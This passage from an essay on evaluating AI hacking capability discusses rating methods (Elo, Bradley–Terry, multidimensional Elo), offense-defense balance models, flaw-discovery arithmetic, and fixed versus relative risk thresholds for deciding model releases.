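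With this method, the same results in a different order give different ratings. That is reasonable for human players, who improve and decline, but a frozen AI model doesn't change between matches. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of social games for language models, therefore uses the Bradley–Terry method to fit all the results at once. This sets the ratings so that every player's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

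With one attacker and one defender, this is easy. If the attacker wins 30 matches out of 40, its success rate is 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. (Forty matches is still a small sample. The data fit a lead of anything from about 70 to 310 points.)

The fit determines only the gap between two ratings, so ratings of 1691 and 1500 fit the results as well as 1191 and 1000, and someone has to choose the starting point. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set each other puzzles, gives one arbitrarily chosen model a rating of 1000. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) sets the average rating in each group of competitors to 1500. An attacker rated 1500 on one leaderboard may therefore be much stronger than an attacker rated 1500 on another.

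If an attacker wins every match, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, no finite rating is high enough to fit the data exactly. *SocialGym* and the Eurogame arena both use a correction that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle, so in such cases the size of the attacker's rating lead depends largely on how strong the testers made that correction.

Ratings also depend on what the matches count as a win. In the hacking matches that Balassone and colleagues staged, only three of the eleven decisive wins came from capturing a flag, so a rating fitted to those results would mostly measure something other than the ability to break in.

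### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so the formula gives each a 50% chance against the others, even though paper always beats rock. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found a milder version of this problem among Go programs. They fitted ratings to eight programs and looked closely at three: a version of AlphaGo that used a network for judging positions, a version that used a network for proposing moves, and a rival program, Zen.

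| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Predicted from one rating each | Predicted by the extended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (judging) against AlphaGo (proposing) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (proposing) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (judging) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The ordinary ratings pick the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended method, multidimensional Elo, gets all three right by giving each program a position on a map (x and y) as well as a rating r:

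**log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)**

The part in brackets is positive in one direction around the map and negative in the other. If rock, scissors and paper are evenly spaced around a circle in that order, each beats the next. The method uses three numbers per player instead of one. The extra numbers alone should make it fit past results better, and testers need more matches to estimate them.

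Cycles seem common, though rarely as extreme as in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), real games tend to combine a genuine ranking with some cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most cycles at middle levels of skill, a pattern shaped like a spinning top.

Even without cycles, the gaps between ratings may not add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the ratings predict that A will beat C 90% of the time, but the true figure could be 80%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games in its subtitle as "transitive, not additive", meaning that the ratings rank players correctly but get the distances between them wrong.

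AI hacking contests may well have the same problem. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a model called alias1 competed against GPT-5 on ten machines, winning two, drawing four and losing four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won three, drew five and lost two. Ratings based on these results, with draws counted as half, would predict that GPT-5 takes about 65% of the points against Claude Sonnet 4. Ten machines are far too few to trust that figure, and only a match between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could confirm it.

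Attackers don't usually fight each other, so a security test rarely contains a literal cycle. What happens instead is that the ranking of attackers depends on the defender. Suppose one attacker specialises in phishing and another in software flaws:

| | Company with careless staff | Company with unpatched servers |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing specialist | 80% | 30% |
| Software specialist | 50% | 60% |

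Both attackers succeed 55% of the time on average, so they get the same rating. The formula therefore predicts that each will succeed 65% of the time against the first company and 45% against the second. All four predictions are wrong, and a defender who relied on the ratings wouldn't know which attacker to prepare for.

Relative measures also depend on the choice of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player's rating can rise just because testers add more copies of an opponent it beats. They propose Nash averaging, which weights the opponents so that extra copies make no difference. That is sensible for ranking game-playing programs, but a measure of risk should weight each kind of defence by how many targets have it, because the "copies" are real companies that could lose money. For example, if three quarters of all companies have careless staff, the phishing specialist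 succeeds 68% of the time on average and the software specialist 53%.

### Three kinds of target

Suppose an old attacker and a new one face targets with weak, typical and strong defences. Partway through, many of the defenders upgrade:

| | Weak defences | Typical defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacker's success | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| New attacker's success | 95% | 50% | 20% |
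| Share of targets before the upgrade | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of targets after the upgrade | 5% | 45% | 50% |

To get the average, a tester multiplies each success rate by the share of targets it applies to and adds the results. For the old attacker, that is 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 36%. The new attacker's average is 53% before the upgrade and 37% afterwards.

| Measure | Old attacker | New attacker, before the upgrade | New attacker, after the upgrade |
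|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test against a typical defence | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all targets | 36% | 53% | 37% |
| Success against the weakest targets | 80% | 95% | 95% |

The fixed test correctly shows that the new attacker is more capable, but it doesn't reflect the upgrade. The average suggests that the upgrade has almost cancelled out the new attacker's advantage. But attacks on the weakest 5% of targets still succeed 95% of the time.

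The worst-off measure doesn't show how many organisations are in the weakest group. Out of 1,000 organisations, the number with weak defences has fallen from 200 to 50, but the 95% success rate for attacks on that group doesn't reflect this large improvement. A tester should therefore report the group's size along with the attack success rate.

The new attacker still matters, though the average could suggest otherwise. Against the upgraded defences, the old attacker would have succeeded only 22.5% of the time. The new one raises that rate by almost 15 percentage points, nearly as much as the 17 it added before the upgrade.

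All these averages are for attackers who choose their targets at random. If half the attacks after the upgrade went to the weakest 5% of targets, the new attacker's average would be about 65%, higher than before anyone upgraded. Attackers who can scan the internet for weak targets have a strong reason to focus on them.

The people in the weakest group often can't do much to improve their position. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually where software is easy to patch, as on phones and in web browsers. But cars, fridges and electrical transformers are now online too, and old banking and airline systems run on networks. Schneier and Raghavan expect some of these systems to be patched too slowly, and think there may be a few years of constant hacks.

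### When both sides get stronger

In that example, the defenders upgraded while the attacker stayed the same. A new AI model usually helps both sides, so it matters whether equal improvements cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that they often don't. In their models of ground invasions and software flaws, growth on both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

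For software, they count the flaws that an attacker finds and the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws, the attacker has found A of them and the defender has found D, the expected number is:

**usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N**

Neither A nor D can exceed N. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, nobody introduces new flaws, and a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. The last assumption is doubtful, since Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported by November. The right-hand column below shows what happens if defenders fix only 40% of what they find.

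| Flaws each side finds (of 100) | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Usable flaws if they fix 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 21 | 26 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 70 | 21 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so attackers can use nearly all of their discoveries. Once both find most of the flaws, few remain that only the attackers know about. Better search tools on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided defenders fix more than half of what they find. If they fix half or less, better tools keep helping attackers, however good the tools become.

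*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which attackers' interest in a flaw grows over time. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. As a rough illustration, suppose attacks on each unpatched flaw increase by 10% a week. If defenders patch 5% of the remaining flaws each week, total attacks grow by 4.5% a week (1.10 × 0.95). If they patch 15%, total attacks fall by 6.5% a week. An average patching time is therefore of little use to a tester who doesn't know how fast attacks are growing.

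Some defenders think they are already close to the favourable end. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls the browser's defects "finite" and expects defenders to "finally find them all". Mozilla supports this in *The zero-days are numbered* by noting that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen so far. That is reassuring about the kind of flaw involved, but a large number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws are left.

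The overlap between two searches would be better evidence. Suppose the defender finds 200 flaws and an independent team finds 100, of which 50 are also on the defender's list. This suggests that the defender has found about half of all the flaws, and that the total is about 400. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimated total will be too low. The same tendency helps defenders, because attackers with similar tools are more likely to find flaws that defenders already know about.

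*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a follow-up to a review of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, also predicts that the discovery of flaws will favour defenders in the long run, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches roll out slowly. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* finds that the latest models have sped up discovery but not repairs. For now, the right-hand column of the table seems to describe much of the world's software more accurately.

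Cost could also delay the turning point. Withers (2025) warns in *Tipping the Scales* that defenders may not be able to afford the most powerful models for everything they protect, while an attacker needs to search only a small part of it. If a thorough search costs $100 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would pay $500,000 to search them all. An attacker looking for a single way in might find one after searching 50 systems for $5,000. This gap narrows as models get cheaper.

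Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough for the balance to turn in the defender's favour:

- A full defence at any one point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Before that, the attacker can find a poorly covered point.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but succeeds to some extent if it gets through anywhere.

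Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with interceptors without some of them getting in each other's way. If each side fires the same number of missiles, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship, then 10 attacking missiles produce one hit on average and 100 produce ten. The attacker's success rate is 10% in both cases, so a head-to-head measure would show no change even though the ship takes ten times as many hits.

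### Could a relative measure excuse anything?

One objection to comparing an AI system with other AI systems is that if the baseline moves, any capability will eventually look acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* both raise it.

A comparison with defenders is less vulnerable, because the attacker's success rate rises whenever defences fall behind, no matter how many rivals have released similar models. But it can still understate the risk if the developer chooses which defences to test against. In the example with three kinds of target, a developer that tested the new attacker only against strong defences would report a 20% success rate and leave out the targets with weaker defences.

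An absolute limit on the result is the best protection against this. Ziosi and colleagues describe how Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These limits don't loosen because other plants are dangerous. Europe's fraud-rate limits work the same way.

Fixed capability thresholds also face the underlying difficulty. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these thresholds often neglect the threat landscape, which makes it hard to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

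### Finding out what defenders can do

Defenders don't publish their weaknesses, and the weakest ones may not know what theirs are. Testers therefore use stand-ins, and the results can depend heavily on which stand-in they choose. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, examined a popular simulation in which AI agents defend a company's network against a scripted attacker. The agents lose points when users can't work or the attacker does damage. Rice and colleagues ran the two best-known defenders against the standard attacker and against one they had designed to concentrate on doing damage:

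| Defender | Standard attacker | Damage-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL | −136 | −843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as much against the new attacker, even though neither had changed. H-MARL did better both times, so the standard attacker is adequate for ranking these two. But losses against it would be a badly misleading estimate of how much damage a real attacker might do.

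Even the ranking means less than it seems. The simulator deducts a point each time a defender gives the order to restore a computer, a penalty missing from the benchmark's published reward tables. This penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. The defenders also make random choices, and the scores of two identical copies can differ by up to 15 points, while fewer than 5 points separate the top two entries on the leaderboard. Rice and colleagues checked five published comparisons and found that none gave all the details a reader would need to compare the scores.

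Opponent-relative measures are still useful, but a tester should use several opponents and report the whole range of results. In the earlier example, someone who knows nothing about the mix of targets can only say that the new attacker's average success rate is between 20% and 95%. Partial information about real defences can narrow that range, even if nobody can do a full census. If they learn that at least half of the targets have strong defences, the upper limit falls to 57.5%.

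### Joining one year's scores to the next

Testing a system, such as a malware detector, against both a frozen opponent and a current one shows which side has changed. But the frozen opponent will eventually become too easy to beat, so testers have to replace it before then.

Evaluators can link the old scale to the new one by running some of the same attackers against both reference defenders. Suppose last year's attacker beats the old defender 75% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, which makes the new defender 191 Elo points stronger. If this year's attacker beats the new defender 85% of the time, it is about 300 points above the new defender and about 490 above the old one.

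That implies a success rate of about 94% against the old defender, which the testers can check. If the actual rate is close to 94%, they can reasonably place both years on one scale. If it is only 70%, the attacker is probably good against modern defences in particular, and a single rating would not show this. The check requires one extra set of matches and is much more informative than two leaderboards with no competitors in common.

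### A fixed threshold to start, a relative measure to decide

A developer can use a fixed threshold to decide when to investigate and a relative measure to decide what to do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) already uses its main threshold partly for the first purpose, as a reason for further risk assessments or safeguards.

The fixed test should be cheap enough to run during development, and its threshold should be fairly low. Crossing it would commit the developer only to a closer assessment, so a false alarm does little harm, whereas a threshold that is too high can miss models like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The developer would keep provisional safeguards in place until it finished the assessment, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

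The assessment itself would measure success against weak, typical and strong defences in current use. For a hacking model, the rule might look like this (the percentages are only for illustration):

| Average success | Success against the weakest group | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | Up to 60% | General release with normal monitoring |
| Up to 40% | Above 60% | General release without the riskiest hacking functions, while the developer helps the weakest group |
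| Above 40% | Any | Vetted defenders only |

In the earlier example, the new attacker's average success rate is 53% before the upgrade, so it would be released only to vetted defenders. After the upgrade, the average falls to 37%, which would allow a wider release, but the riskiest functions would stay restricted because the attacker succeeds 95% of the time against the weakest targets.

Safeguards should be easier to tighten than to loosen. A developer could tighten them after one bad result, but loosen them only after two good results in a row and evidence that defenders had installed their upgrades. Similarly, European banks that lose their exemption from customer authentication must stay within the limit for a full quarter before using the exemption again. An outside evaluator should choose the reference opponents, because the developer benefits from a low score.

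The developer would need a separate assessment for each kind of misuse. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so a good result against malware detectors does not justify relaxing safeguards against phishing.

### Where defence is slow or one success is too many

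Biological weapons are the clearest case for a fixed threshold. A software company can release a patch overnight, but nobody can update people's immune systems that fast, and even the first Covid vaccines took most of a year. Because these defenses change so slowly, testers have little reason to keep remeasuring them. Testers also can't stage a realistic contest between a pathogen and a population.

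It is far from clear that better biology on both sides would ever favour defenders against attacks with pathogens. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave these attacks to future work, but one of their four conditions for guaranteeing that the balance turns in defenders' favour is that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. A vaccine usually covers one disease or a few related ones, and an attacker can choose another. Defenders could still gain the advantage without full coverage, but the conditions would no longer guarantee it.

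Capability is also a better guide to risk for biological weapons than for spam. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' frameworks share nearly the same core threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Lack of expertise is one of the main obstacles to such an attack, and a model can remove it. Other obstacles remain, such as getting a laboratory and dangerous materials, so the Forum doesn't treat the threshold as a complete estimate of risk.

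Even this threshold contains a comparison, because "significantly" means compared with what people could do otherwise. The Forum sees advantages in using the resources of a particular year as the baseline, but it warns that a fixed baseline may prove too inflexible in the long run, and that companies haven't agreed on how much help is significant. The threshold also depends partly on defences, since developers would have a good reason to review it if protections along the supply chain for dangerous materials became much stronger.

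A fixed threshold also makes sense where a single success would be a catastrophe, because testers can't measure very small chances of success. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 independent trials without a success. For a limit of one in a million, they would need about three million. They also can't wait to measure the rate from real outcomes, because the first recorded loss would already be a catastrophe.

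Fixed thresholds are still right for some cyberattacks. An attack that destroyed many large electrical transformers could leave a region without power for months, because operators can't replace them as quickly as Mozilla updates a browser. A developer could reasonably set a fixed limit on a model's ability to attack industrial equipment and judge the same model's phishing emails by their cost per success against current filters.
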